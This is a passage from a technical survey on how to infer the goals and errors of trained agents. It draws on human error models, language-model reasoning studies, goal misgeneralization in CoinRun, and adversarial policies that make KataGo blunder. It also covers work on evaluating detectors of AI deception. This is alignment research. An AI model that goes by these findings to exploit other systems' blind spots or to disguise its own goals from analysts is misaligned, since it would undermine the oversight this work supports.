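The normative assumption is that the agent's behaviour changes because it is finding out what it likes. Someone who smokes more every month would then seem to be discovering how much they enjoy it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* also aims to infer the reward itself from an agent that is still learning.

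### Estimating how skilled each person is

A simpler approach is to learn, besides the reward, only how reliably a person chooses well. Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, infer a person's expertise, represented by $\beta$, along with the weights they place on known features of the task. In simulations, their error measures were on average about a hundred times smaller than when the analyst assumed the wrong preferences or expertise.

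The feature weights can't be negative, so the analyst has to know in advance which features the person likes. This constraint rules out the reversed goal that Shah and colleagues had to avoid, but it still doesn't separate the person's skill from the strength of their preferences.

People may be good at one part of a task and bad at another. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the constant $\beta$ with a function of the state, $\beta(s)$. Under this model, the best action in each state is still the most likely one, as long as $\beta(s)$ is positive. Letting $\beta$ vary also makes it harder to compare the strength of preferences across states. If someone picks their favourite more reliably at lunch than at breakfast, they may care more about lunch or be more awake.

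With several people, the analyst can also use the differences between them. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume that everyone follows a diluted version of one optimal policy $\pi^*$. If there are $n$ actions and person $i$ has expertise $\rho_i(s)$ in state $s$, between 0 and 1, then

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{n}$$

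A person's expertise in a state depends on how well their skills match those the state requires. For instance, someone might be good at washing dishes but bad at vacuuming, and the method can learn each job from whoever does it best.

Even this restricted model can be ambiguous. Suppose that in some state one person picks A over B 80% of the time and another 70%. The optimal policy may be to always pick A, with expertise levels of 0.6 and 0.4, or to pick A 90% of the time, with levels of 0.75 and 0.5. Beliaev and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the optimal policy is unique if the analyst knows which skills each state requires and the states share skills. A person's expertise in one state is tied to their expertise in others, so the analyst can't adjust it freely to fit the wrong policy.

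Their method beat the alternatives in 21 of 23 comparisons, including robot control and chess endgames, with an average improvement of 7%. It learns a policy without inferring a reward. Its normative assumption is that people's mistakes are random, so the action that skilled people take most often is the right one. The method will therefore also learn any mistake that everyone makes, such as walking to the closed café because they believe it is open.

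In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024) infer a reward and allow for systematic errors. In their model, person $i$ acts on $R + \epsilon_i$, where $R$ is the true reward and $\epsilon_i$ is a personal bias, and chooses with precision $\beta_i$. The data can't separate $R$ from the biases, because adding something to $R$ and subtracting it from every $\epsilon_i$ doesn't change behaviour. The method could set $R$ to zero and treat everything each person wants as bias. To prevent this, Beliaev and Pedarsani penalise large biases.

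Suppose three equally precise people act as if a doughnut were worth 1, 2 and 3 more than a salad. Many combinations of reward and bias fit this behavior. The penalty selects the one with the smallest sum of squared biases, in which the doughnut is truly worth 2 more than the salad, the average of the three values. The normative assumption is therefore that biases cancel out across people. If the doughnut is really worth less than the salad but all three people give in to temptation, the estimate is still 2.

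Beliaev and Pedarsani tested the method on a grid with five simulated people at a time, whose biases they drew at random with an average of zero. The method collected 30.3% more reward on average than standard inverse reinforcement learning. In one example, the simulated people visited one corner too often, which led the standard method to overvalue that corner. The new method corrected the error. But the simulated people satisfied the assumption that biases cancel out, so the test doesn't show what happens with a bias that everyone shares.

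The method also learned better policies than competing methods from mixed data in several other tasks. In the Atari games Space Invaders and Qbert, where the data came from an expert program and human players, it scored 17% higher than the standard method it builds on. Beliaev and Pedarsani didn't check the inferred rewards outside the grid, where rewards are hard to interpret, and they give no guarantee that their method infers rewards more accurately than the standard one.

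### Letting a language model propose the explanation

In all of these methods, a researcher decides what form the errors can take. Since 2025, some researchers have given part of this job to language models. *AutoToM* (2025) automates the approach of Baker and colleagues. A language model suggests what the agent might believe and want, and Bayesian inference finds which suggestions best explain the agent's actions. *AutoToM* also chooses and keeps adjusting the structure of its model of the agent, including whether the agent sees everything around it.

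*AutoToM* assumes that the agent acts rationally given the beliefs and goals in the model. It can explain the walk to the closed café by a false belief, but it has to attribute a planning error to something else. The language model's suggestions are also a normative assumption, because the method can't conclude that someone likes locked doors if the language model never suggests it. These suggestions presumably reflect how people explain each other's behaviour in the training text, so the method will share any mistakes common in those explanations.

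Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, leave out beliefs and goals. They argue that much everyday behaviour follows a script, such as waiting for the green light and then crossing. Their method asks a language model to write short Python programs that could have produced the observed actions. It then weights each program $\lambda$ by

$$P(\lambda \mid \text{actions}) \;\propto\; P(\lambda) \prod_t P(a_t \mid o_t, \lambda)$$

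where $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$. A program gives the action it predicts a probability of $1-\varepsilon$ and divides the rest equally among the other actions. With five actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one wrong prediction reduces a program's weight by a factor of 36 compared with a program that was right.

Jha and colleagues tested this approach on simulated agents in a grid world and a household simulator, and on people in the grid world. They report that it was up to 50% more accurate than the alternatives, which included *AutoToM*, and predicted people's actions about as well as other people did. The agents in the household simulator did have goals, since they were language models carrying out assigned tasks, such as cleaning up all the toys in a bedroom.

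A program that maps observations directly to actions corresponds to the indifferent planner in Mindermann and Armstrong's argument. Jha and colleagues need no normative assumption because they only predict what the agent will do. Some of the programs may still contain something like a goal, since a few of the hand-written agents search for a target such as every green block, and a good program for such an agent might do the same. But an analyst who wants to help the agent has to decide whether it wants the blocks or is only following a routine, and a program that reproduces the agent's behavior perfectly is consistent with both.

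## Whether trained neural policies err in ways these models describe

The error models so far describe people, or simulated agents that researchers programmed to make a particular error. A neural network acquires its errors in training, so nobody knows in advance which model will fit them. Researchers can study these errors separately from the network's goals by giving it a known task, through a prompt or the reward in training. The network could still be pursuing a different goal, but this is less of a concern in simple games and mazes where it usually performs well.

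### Wrong turns in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model from OpenAI, on 300 grids. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time. Its accuracy, the share of steps that lay on a shortest route to the goal, fell from 97.3% on grids 7 squares wide to 78.7% on grids 15 squares wide. Accuracy was 100% without obstacles and 66.6% in the densest mazes.

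Random noise can explain part of this. Suppose the trained model chooses moves according to the Boltzmann model, and each extra step reduces its reward by one. In a corridor, one move is right, turning back adds two steps, and bumping into either wall adds one. An accuracy of 66.6% requires a $\beta$ of about 1.5. In an open grid, the same $\beta$ predicts 95% accuracy where two moves lead towards the goal and 87% where only one does. It therefore correctly predicts far fewer errors than in a maze, but not the perfect score. The effect of size is harder to explain, because a corridor in a large maze offers the same moves as one in a small maze, with the same number of extra steps for each mistake, so $\beta$ would have to fall as the grid grows.

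The model may instead have a false belief about where things are. Arghal and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads information from a network's internal activity, to reconstruct the model's map of the grid. The reconstructed maps labelled about 70% of squares correctly. They showed the goal and the model's own position in roughly the right places but did not show walls clearly. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on its reconstructed map. The share was 88.4% in the sparsest grids with obstacles and 37.4% in the densest mazes. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

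The model may not plan with this map. Across all sizes, its moves fit the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one (87% against 83%). Arghal and colleagues suggest this is because the probe reduces a blurred location to a single square. But the model's moves did not change when they altered the internal activity in a single layer, at the kind of position in the text where the probe reads it. The probe also reads the map before the model starts to reason in writing, with the true grid still in view.

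### Lookahead that doesn't reach the choice

Recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can observe some of their search directly. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a tournament of 1,404 games between 27 language models, using the four-in-a-row game in which van Opheusden and colleagues had measured how far ahead people look. Full reasoning was available for only 14 of the models, which left 9,696 traces.

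GPT-5 converted each trace into a tree of the moves the player considered, the replies it expected, and so on. A person also converted 140 traces by hand, and the two sets of trees were very similar (0.956 on a scale where 1 means identical). The models' deepest lines averaged 1.0 to 3.5 moves, counting each side's moves separately, compared with 4 to 6 for people. The comparison is rough because van Opheusden and colleagues inferred people's depth from their choices, while Chen and colleagues read the models' depth from text.

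Models that wrote larger trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B also won more when Chen and colleagues set it to reason for longer, which suggests that the extra reasoning helped. But the benefit seems to come from considering more first moves, since depth no longer predicted the win rate once they controlled for that number.

They then tried to predict each choice from its tree. All their observation models score positions with a heuristic like that of van Opheusden and colleagues, then turn the scores into choices with the Boltzmann formula. The full-tree model scores the positions at the ends of the written lines and works backwards, assuming each side picks its best move. The myopic model scores only the position right after each candidate move.

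The myopic model fitted better than the full-tree model for all 13 language models with enough data. When only one of the two predicted the move correctly, it was the myopic model 1,236 times and the full-tree model 512 times. A third version fitted the weight given to deeper positions, and that weight was close to zero for every language model. With a more general heuristic, it was zero for ten of them and at most 0.44 for the others. By contrast, van Opheusden and colleagues found that tree search predicted people's moves better than a myopic model did.

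The full-tree model may fail partly because the trees are sparse. The 140 hand-transcribed traces contain on average 5.7 first moves but only 1.3 replies, so most candidate moves have no reply. The full-tree model therefore often compares a position where it is the opponent's turn with one where it is the player's. Chen and colleagues simulated choices from both models and showed that their method can usually tell which one produced the data. This result doesn't rule out a third process that uses the lookahead in some other way.

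In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues tested the role of the written text more directly by deleting paragraphs from the reasoning of three language models and having each model choose its move again from what remained. Deleting only the paragraphs that announced the final decision changed the move in at most 2.1% of cases. The table shows how often the move changed when they also deleted other paragraphs.

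| Further paragraphs deleted | Model 1 (%) | Model 2 (%) | Model 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All about the chosen move | 32.0 | 38.8 | 60.2 |
| The same, except those that mention only the player's own next move | 4.1 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| The same, except those and any that mention only the opponent's replies | 3.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| All about the rejected move with the longest analysis | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

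The choice rarely changed in the two middle rows, where paragraphs that follow a line through several moves were removed, so the models seldom needed that text when making it. But a paragraph that mentions only the next move may still carry the result of a deeper search, for example by stating that the move wins. In the first row, the models repeated their choice 40% to 68% of the time even with all analysis of it removed, so much of what determines the choice lies outside that analysis.

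Of the observation models in earlier sections, shallow search with a depth of one and a heuristic fits these results best. Language models whose heuristic gave more weight to their opponent's threats won more games, probably because a player who recognises a dangerous pattern doesn't need to work out the reply that would exploit it. Chen and colleagues compare this shallow evaluation to what Collins and colleagues found in human novices playing unfamiliar games.

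The results cover only one game. They also come mostly from open-weight models, because the developers of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini release only summaries of the reasoning. The method detects only search that appears in the text, but a network can also look ahead in its internal activity.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

There is good evidence for this kind of internal planning in networks trained by reinforcement learning. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that learned the game without an explicit model of its dynamics. Probes could use the network's internal activity to predict, for each square, which way it would later push a box.

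To test whether the network uses this information, Bush and colleagues edited its activity to represent a longer route for a box than the one it would normally choose. The network then took the longer route in 56% to 81% of test levels, depending on the layer edited, compared with 4% to 32% for random edits. The plans grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they improved when the network had extra time. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced part of the mechanism to connections that extend a plan. These connections encode how each action changes a position, which amounts to a partial model of the dynamics.

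An earlier study, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* by Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), finds that the network acts too early when it has too little time to compute. In levels where placing the first box can block the others, it pushes that box about four steps too soon. Giving the network six extra steps of computation at the start prevents this mistake and raises its success rate across a whole set of levels by 4.7%.

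This is the closest match to the models of Jacob and colleagues and of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in which a limited search leads to a bad plan. However, the search algorithm in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model would probably be wrong about which levels are hard, because the benefit of extra time was unrelated to the number of states that A\* has to examine. The researchers also found no sign that the network compares the values of several complete plans, though they have low confidence in this result.

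The network sometimes walks in circles before an irreversible push, although every step reduces its reward by 0.1. Its plan changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times, so it is probably giving up a little reward for more time to compute. An analyst using the Boltzmann model would instead treat the circles as random errors or infer a positive reward for walking.

### The pull of a familiar action

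Some errors look more like habits. Arghal and colleagues also built grids in which GPT-OSS-20B had to fetch a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. When they removed the door and left the now useless key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Less than 3% of its moves were wrong, but 75% of those went towards the key. In another set of grids with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

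An analyst who didn't know the goal and assumed $\beta = 1$ could infer from those two routes that the model values a key at about 0.7 units. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. In terms of information costs, this would mean that its default policy favours keys. Their data can't distinguish this habit from a small reward for picking up keys, but testing the model with more time to think might.

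In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 2, a family of language models from Google, choose repeatedly between buttons with unknown average payouts. The prompt listed earlier presses and their rewards. When one of ten buttons appeared very often in that list, the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, pressed it 96% of the time, even if it paid badly. The largest, with 27 billion parameters, pressed it only 14% of the time. Schmied and colleagues suggest that the smallest model learned to copy frequent actions when it was trained to predict text.

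The larger models had a different problem. Over 50 presses, they tried only 6.5 of the ten buttons on average, then kept pressing the best one they had found. An agent that cares only about its next reward would do the same, since the benefits of exploring come later. A short planning horizon could therefore explain this behavior, but a further experiment makes that explanation less likely.

Schmied and colleagues told the largest model to use a standard rule for balancing exploration and reward. The rule scores each button by its average reward plus a bonus that is larger for buttons the player has tried less often. The model had to calculate these scores before each press and then act on them. Its calculation gave the right button in 87% of cases. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time (64% in the paper's introduction) it pressed the best of the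 buttons it had already tried.

The researchers call this the gap between knowing and doing. The best fit is a default policy of pressing the best button so far, with a $\beta$ so low that the calculation hardly changes the choice. A false belief doesn't explain the gap, because the calculation was correct, and a short horizon explains it poorly, because the rule already accounted for the value of exploring. Schmied and colleagues tested only Gemma 2, but Chen and colleagues' results suggest a similar gap in newer and larger models, which also write out analysis that their choices don't reflect.

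### Chess solutions that a network computes and discards

Researchers can observe the same kind of gap inside the chess engine Leela. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) showed that in some positions the network that proposes Leela's moves looks ahead without the engine's external search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, but that its look-ahead varies greatly from one position to another, which means no single search depth would describe it.

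In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied puzzles that this network gets wrong. They connected each of its 15 layers directly to the part that outputs a move, which shows what the network would play if its computation stopped at that layer. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer produced the winning move but the final output was a different one. Most of these solutions (87.3%) involve a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

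Shallow search doesn't explain these errors. The later moves of the winning line were still present in the network's internal activity, and disrupting that activity made the winning move less likely. The network also evaluated the positions correctly in 97.0% of these puzzles. Its separate output for the chance of winning was higher after the winning move than after the move it chose.

Sandmann and colleagues found that the last layers increasingly favour safe moves. When they pushed the internal activity against this tendency, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles in their main set of discarded solutions. In a general set, the network gained 519 puzzles and lost 129. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change does more than restore discarded solutions. Attacking moves are correct more often in puzzles than in ordinary games, so a push towards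 attack would probably help anyway. The experiment is good evidence that a tendency towards safety contributes to the errors, but weaker evidence that it is the main cause.

The formula with a default policy describes this pattern well. Suppose the default makes a quiet move 50 times as likely as a sacrifice, and lookahead triples the odds of the sacrifice. The network then sacrifices about 6% of the time. At $\beta = 1$, an analyst who assumes a uniform default will infer that the quiet move is worth 2.8 units more than the sacrifice, even though the network's lookahead favors the sacrifice by 1.1 units.

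The training reward did not cause the errors. Developers train this network to match the results of a much longer search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the puzzles, it gave the winning move 93.1% of its weight on average.

### Blunders by superhuman Go programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. The first program got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early and lose on points. After they stopped KataGo from doing this, a second program learned to lead it into letting a large ring of its stones be captured. Otherwise, this second program plays so badly that amateurs beat it.

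The second program won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search. It won 95.7% of games when the patched KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of games against the original KataGo searching 10 million positions per move.

No value of $\beta$ explains both these blunders and KataGo's normal play. Suppose that when one of two moves lowers KataGo's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, KataGo picks that move one time in 20. The Boltzmann model then predicts that it would pick a move that is 90 points worse about once in $10^{23}$ choices. An analyst who trusted this prediction would conclude that KataGo's goal was to lose. The errors also appear mainly against one opponent, which is one sign that a chess player is losing on purpose.

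A limited search budget doesn't explain the blunders well either, since they persist with a very large budget. KataGo also doesn't have a false belief in the sense of the earlier models, because its input includes the whole board and its search uses the real rules. The error is probably in its heuristic. If the network misevaluates every position where KataGo has a large ring of stones, nearly all the positions at the end of its search will have the same wrong estimate, and a bigger search won't help until it reaches the capture.

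### Unfamiliar or just difficult

One view is that such errors come from the range of situations the network encountered in training, rather than from any limit on its planning. The chess and Go results support this. Sandmann and colleagues think their puzzle positions most likely never occurred in training, and that the preference for safety makes sense in ordinary games. KataGo learned by playing itself, so it would rarely have faced an opponent that played so badly in every other way.

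The experiments with Gemma 2 offer more direct support, because Schmied and colleagues changed the training but not the network. When they trained the smallest model on the rewards from the button task, it pressed the most frequent button much less often (35% instead of 70% when that button had few repetitions). An extra reward for untried buttons raised the share of buttons it tried from 50% to 70%. When they instead trained it to imitate a near-optimal algorithm, it did about as well as the algorithm, even without written reasoning. The network was therefore large enough for the task, and its original errors came from what it had learned.

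But planning limits matter too. In the Sokoban experiment, the same network made fewer premature pushes on the same levels when it had more time. Leela's full engine also finds the discarded solutions if it searches for long enough, though search failed to correct KataGo's misjudgment in most games.

More training examples don't always help either. KataGo's developer added positions from these attacks to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a newly trained attacker still beat the updated program in 56% of games when the program searched 65,536 positions per move. That attacker used a larger ring with a different shape. The extra training seems to have made attacks harder without teaching KataGo to handle rings in general. To predict its errors, an analyst would have to know both which examples the network saw and what it learned from them.

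It is hard to tell whether a language model errs because a task is unfamiliar or because it is difficult, since unfamiliar tasks are often difficult too. Large, dense mazes are probably rarer in training text than small, open ones, and they also take more planning. The grids with a useless key come closer to separating the two causes, because removing the door makes the task easier but less conventional. Accuracy was slightly lower without the door (97.2% against 98.7%), but with about 100 runs of each kind, the difference could be due to chance.

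The training-distribution view also needs a measure of familiarity that doesn't depend on the errors. Otherwise its proponents can explain any mistake afterwards by calling the situation unfamiliar. KataGo's developers have released its entire training history, so analysts could check how often large rings occurred in its games. They usually can't do this for language models, because developers rarely publish the training text.

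### What an error model for networks would need

These findings suggest combining several of the earlier models. A possible starting point is

$$\pi(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a \mid s)\, e^{\beta\, \hat{Q}_d(s,a)}$$

where $\hat{Q}_d$ is the value the network gets by looking $d$ steps ahead with its internal dynamics and then relying on a learned heuristic. Each part would have to differ from the versions that researchers use for people:

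- The default policy $\pi_0$ has to depend on the situation. The useless key, the frequent button and the quiet chess move are all pulls towards what was common or successful in training.
- The heuristic needs errors that are large and consistent in certain kinds of position, such as those with rings in Go. Independent noise on each estimate would average out over a large search.
- The search depth $d$ has to be the depth that affects the choice, which may be much less than the depth in the written reasoning. It also has to vary with the position and the time available.

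None of these studies fitted a model with all of these parts. Such a model would also be flexible enough to fit too many kinds of behavior. If the analyst can choose a different default for every situation, the default becomes another version of Mindermann and Armstrong's indifferent planner.

The analyst therefore has to estimate the default and the heuristic from other evidence. This is easier for a network than for a person, because researchers can run a copy of the network on thousands of tasks with known goals, give it more or less time, read its intermediate layers and sometimes retrain it. They would also have to test the error model on new kinds of situations, because a model fitted only to KataGo's ordinary games would predict almost none of its blunders against Wang and colleagues' program.

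## Recovering the goals of trained neural policies

An analyst who doesn't know a network's goal can find even simple behaviour hard to interpret. A well-known example is an agent trained to play CoinRun, a platform game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) put the coin at the right-hand end of every training level. When they moved the coin after training, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

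The agent may want to reach the end, which would be goal misgeneralization. Or it may want the coin and believe the coin is at the end, as the café-goer believes the café is open.

### Test levels for the CoinRun agent

In every training level, a reward for reaching the coin is equivalent to a reward for reaching the end. The training reward therefore didn't favor either goal, and an analyst who watches only training levels can't tell which one the network learned. Observing the network in new levels can distinguish between some of the possible explanations for its behavior.

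| Test level | Wants to go right | Wants to be at the end wall | Wants the coin and thinks it is at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end | Goes right | Goes right | Goes right |
| Coin on the only route | Collects it in passing | Collects it in passing | Collects it in passing |
| Coin in view but off the route | Passes it | Passes it | Turns aside if it recognises the coin |
| Coin in view behind the agent at the end wall | Keeps pushing right | Stays at the wall | Turns back if it recognises the coin |
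| End wall that the agent can walk through | Walks on | Stops at the wall or comes back to it | Walks on if it expects the coin further right |

We can't conclude anything from the top two rows. A simple count of coins isn't enough either, because a moved coin often lies on the agent's way. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a similar agent and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a baseline that made random rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done better only because it can avoid enemies. But Langosco and colleagues' agent also missed the coin less often than a policy that treats the coin as invisible, so their agent may have been slightly drawn to the coin.

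The bottom two rows are more informative. In a level that Armstrong and colleagues show, the agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. An agent that wanted the coin and recognised it would have turned back. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agent walked through it all 114 times that it got there, whereas an agent that wanted to be at the wall would have stopped.

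Two explanations remain. The agent may want to go right, or it may want the coin and be certain, whatever it sees, that the coin is further right. No arrangement of coins and walls can distinguish these explanations, because a belief that no observation can change has the same effect on behaviour as a goal. Changing how much the agent values the coin might distinguish them. Developers could train the agent to avoid coins in small rooms where a coin is always in view, then return it to ordinary levels. If it previously ran right to get the coin, it should now stop. The result would not be conclusive, because the extra training could also change the agent in other ways.

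Langosco and colleagues found that the problem became much rarer when just 2% of training levels had the coin in a random place. This improvement doesn't show whether the network's beliefs or its goal had been wrong, because further training can change either or both. Telling the café-goer about the closure, by contrast, changes only its beliefs.

The network has an actor, which picks the actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. On 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. This is evidence against the idea that the network had learned to recognise the coin anywhere and pursue it. However, the critic gives the highest value to the spot just before the end wall, while the actor moves the agent on through the wall. An analyst who took the critic's estimates to be the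 agent's goal would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

Another of their games has a similar ambiguity. The agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only the chests give a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained it with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. In the test, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Its goal may be to collect keys, or it may be to open chests while expecting more of them, which would have been reasonable in training. But the agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of its own keys that the game displays in a corner, which fits the goal of collecting keys better.

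Armstrong and colleagues' method uses the training levels and some unlabelled images of new ones to propose two reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person chooses one, and the agent trains on it. After this training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The method is proprietary, and it infers the goal the developers may have intended rather than the original agent's goal. Still, the result shows that one answer from a person can be enough when only two candidates remain.

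### What an analyst of a network has and lacks

An analyst can read a network's exact action probabilities. In the example of the walk through the park, it took about 60,000 walks to tell two nearly equal choice rates apart, but for a network the analyst could compare the two probabilities directly. The analyst can also return the network to the same state, change one detail and run it again, in as many environments as needed. The developers know the training reward, which suggests candidate goals, although the network may have learned a different one, as in CoinRun. The analyst can also inspect the network's internal activity.

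However, the analyst lacks a trusted error model, because models of human error only partly describe how networks err. A network's goal may also change with further training, and a language model may behave as if it had different goals under different prompts.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that it is hard to establish what a current language model believes and wants, and that there may be no definite answer. A model that appears to lie in a fictional scenario may be trying to deceive someone or playing a part. A prompt may also change what the model believes, in which case the model is sincerely saying what it believes.

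Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to think that it needs the toilet, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, the second explanation is more likely. For language models, they suggest varying the prompt slightly to change what the model believes, then checking whether its actions change accordingly. This works like moving the coin, but it is informative only if the new prompt doesn't also change the goal.

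### Reward inference on language models

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried to recover a reward that they had chosen. They trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They paired non-toxic outputs from each trained model with toxic outputs from the same model before this training, and looked for a reward function that scores the non-toxic outputs higher. The function is a weighted sum of features in the language model's internal representation of the text.

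The inferred rewards classified 84.15% of test sentences correctly for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one. But Joselowitz and colleagues had sorted the text by toxicity before the inference began, and a classifier trained on that sorting would learn to recognise toxic text whatever the network's goals were. For example, the larger model's inferred reward was more accurate even though training had hardly changed that model's behaviour, reducing its probability of toxic output on a standard set of prompts only from 23.65% to 22.16%. The network's behaviour did matter somewhat, since accuracy for the smaller model was only about 50% when its training had gone badly.

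The inference for the smaller model ran for 60 rounds, each producing a reward function. Eight of these functions classified toxic text well but differed in the size of their rewards. Some mainly penalised toxic text, and others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. The network was trained with a single classifier, so this variety comes from the inference and not from people. Joselowitz and colleagues nevertheless consider it a strength, because the functions may reflect different human preferences.

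Their model has no term for false beliefs or limited planning. If a network avoids the insults it recognises but uses one it doesn't recognise, the inferred reward will penalise that insult less than the others.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, instead use a model that cognitive scientists built for people. In one of their scenarios, a speaker who privately gives a cake between one and five stars has to tell the baker how it tasted, and picks one of eight phrases, such as "not amazing". The probability of phrase $u$ given rating $s$ is

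$$P(u \mid s) \;\propto\; \exp\bigl(\alpha\,[\,\omega_{\text{inf}} U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}} U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}} U_{\text{pre}}\,]\bigr)$$

Here $U_{\text{inf}}$ is the log of the probability that the listener infers the true rating, $U_{\text{soc}}$ is the rating the listener comes to expect, and $U_{\text{pre}}$ measures how well the phrase conveys the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. The analyst infers the three weights $\omega$, and $\alpha$ takes the place of $\beta$.

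Suppose the cake deserves one star. A baker who hears "terrible" assigns an 80% probability to one star and expects 1.3 stars on average, while a baker who hears "not amazing" assigns it 30% and expects 2.3 stars. If $\alpha = 3$ and we leave out the last term, a speaker who puts a weight of 0.7 on information and 0.3 on kindness chooses "terrible" over "not amazing" 76% of the time. With the weights reversed, the speaker chooses "terrible" 23% of the time.

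These numbers depend on what the speaker takes the phrases to mean. If a speaker takes "not amazing" to plainly mean one star, it is being informative when it uses the phrase, but an analyst who doesn't know this would mistake the choice for kindness. Murthy and colleagues therefore separately ask each language model whether each phrase is true of each rating. This is a good way to avoid mistaking a model's beliefs about what words mean for its goals.

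In models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the versions that reason before answering put more weight on information than on kindness. Instructions to be informative or kind shifted these weights in the expected direction, and shifted them more than similar instructions shift people's. Murthy and colleagues also trained smaller open models, whose weights on information and kindness changed most during the first quarter of training. The choice of base model seemed to matter more than the feedback data.

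On held-out answers, the fitted parameters had a mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random parameters. Random parameters are a weak baseline, and the comparison doesn't show how much measuring the meanings separately helped. The large effect of the instructions also suggests that the weights describe a model in a particular role more than a fixed goal.

### Goals left over from earlier training

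Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how goals change when a network trains in stages. They trained 298 agents to find an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, and many of these agents had a second training stage with its own goal object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. Each agent played 27,600 test episodes, covering 276 pairs of objects with 100 mazes per pair.

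Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and assumed the agent chooses between two objects according to the Boltzmann model. For the 108 agents that had trained without other objects in the maze, they fitted the scores to three quarters of the data. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, although their training did not require this.

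Shape usually influenced the agents' preferences more than colour did, and features of the first goal often continued to influence them after the second stage. Brown and Young explain this with a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. Each feature has a weight, and an object's value is the sum of its features' weights. Training on a goal object raises the weights of its features until the object's value reaches a fixed level.

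Suppose this level is 4, all weights start at zero, and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross raises the weights on red and cross to 2 each. If the goal then changes to a red ring, its value is already 2, so the second stage adds only 1 each to the weights on red and ring. The red ring now has a value of 4, but the red cross has a value of 5. Given both, the agent will choose its old goal over its current one 73% of the time.

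The full model also allows for some features being easier to learn than others, and for training on one feature affecting the value of another. It uses 57 parameters for all 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the preferences of two-stage agents better than the alternatives they tried. A version that ignored the order of the stages predicted almost as well, so the order accounts for only a small part of the differences between agents.

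An analyst can use the scores and this model to predict which object an agent will reach, but not to tell whether it goes there because of its goals or because of an error. An agent that learned to find red crosses and now goes to red rings may value red things, or it may mistake the ring for a cross. Limited planning matters less here, because neither object is consistently easier to find across 100 random mazes.

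### Comparing a model's moves with its beliefs

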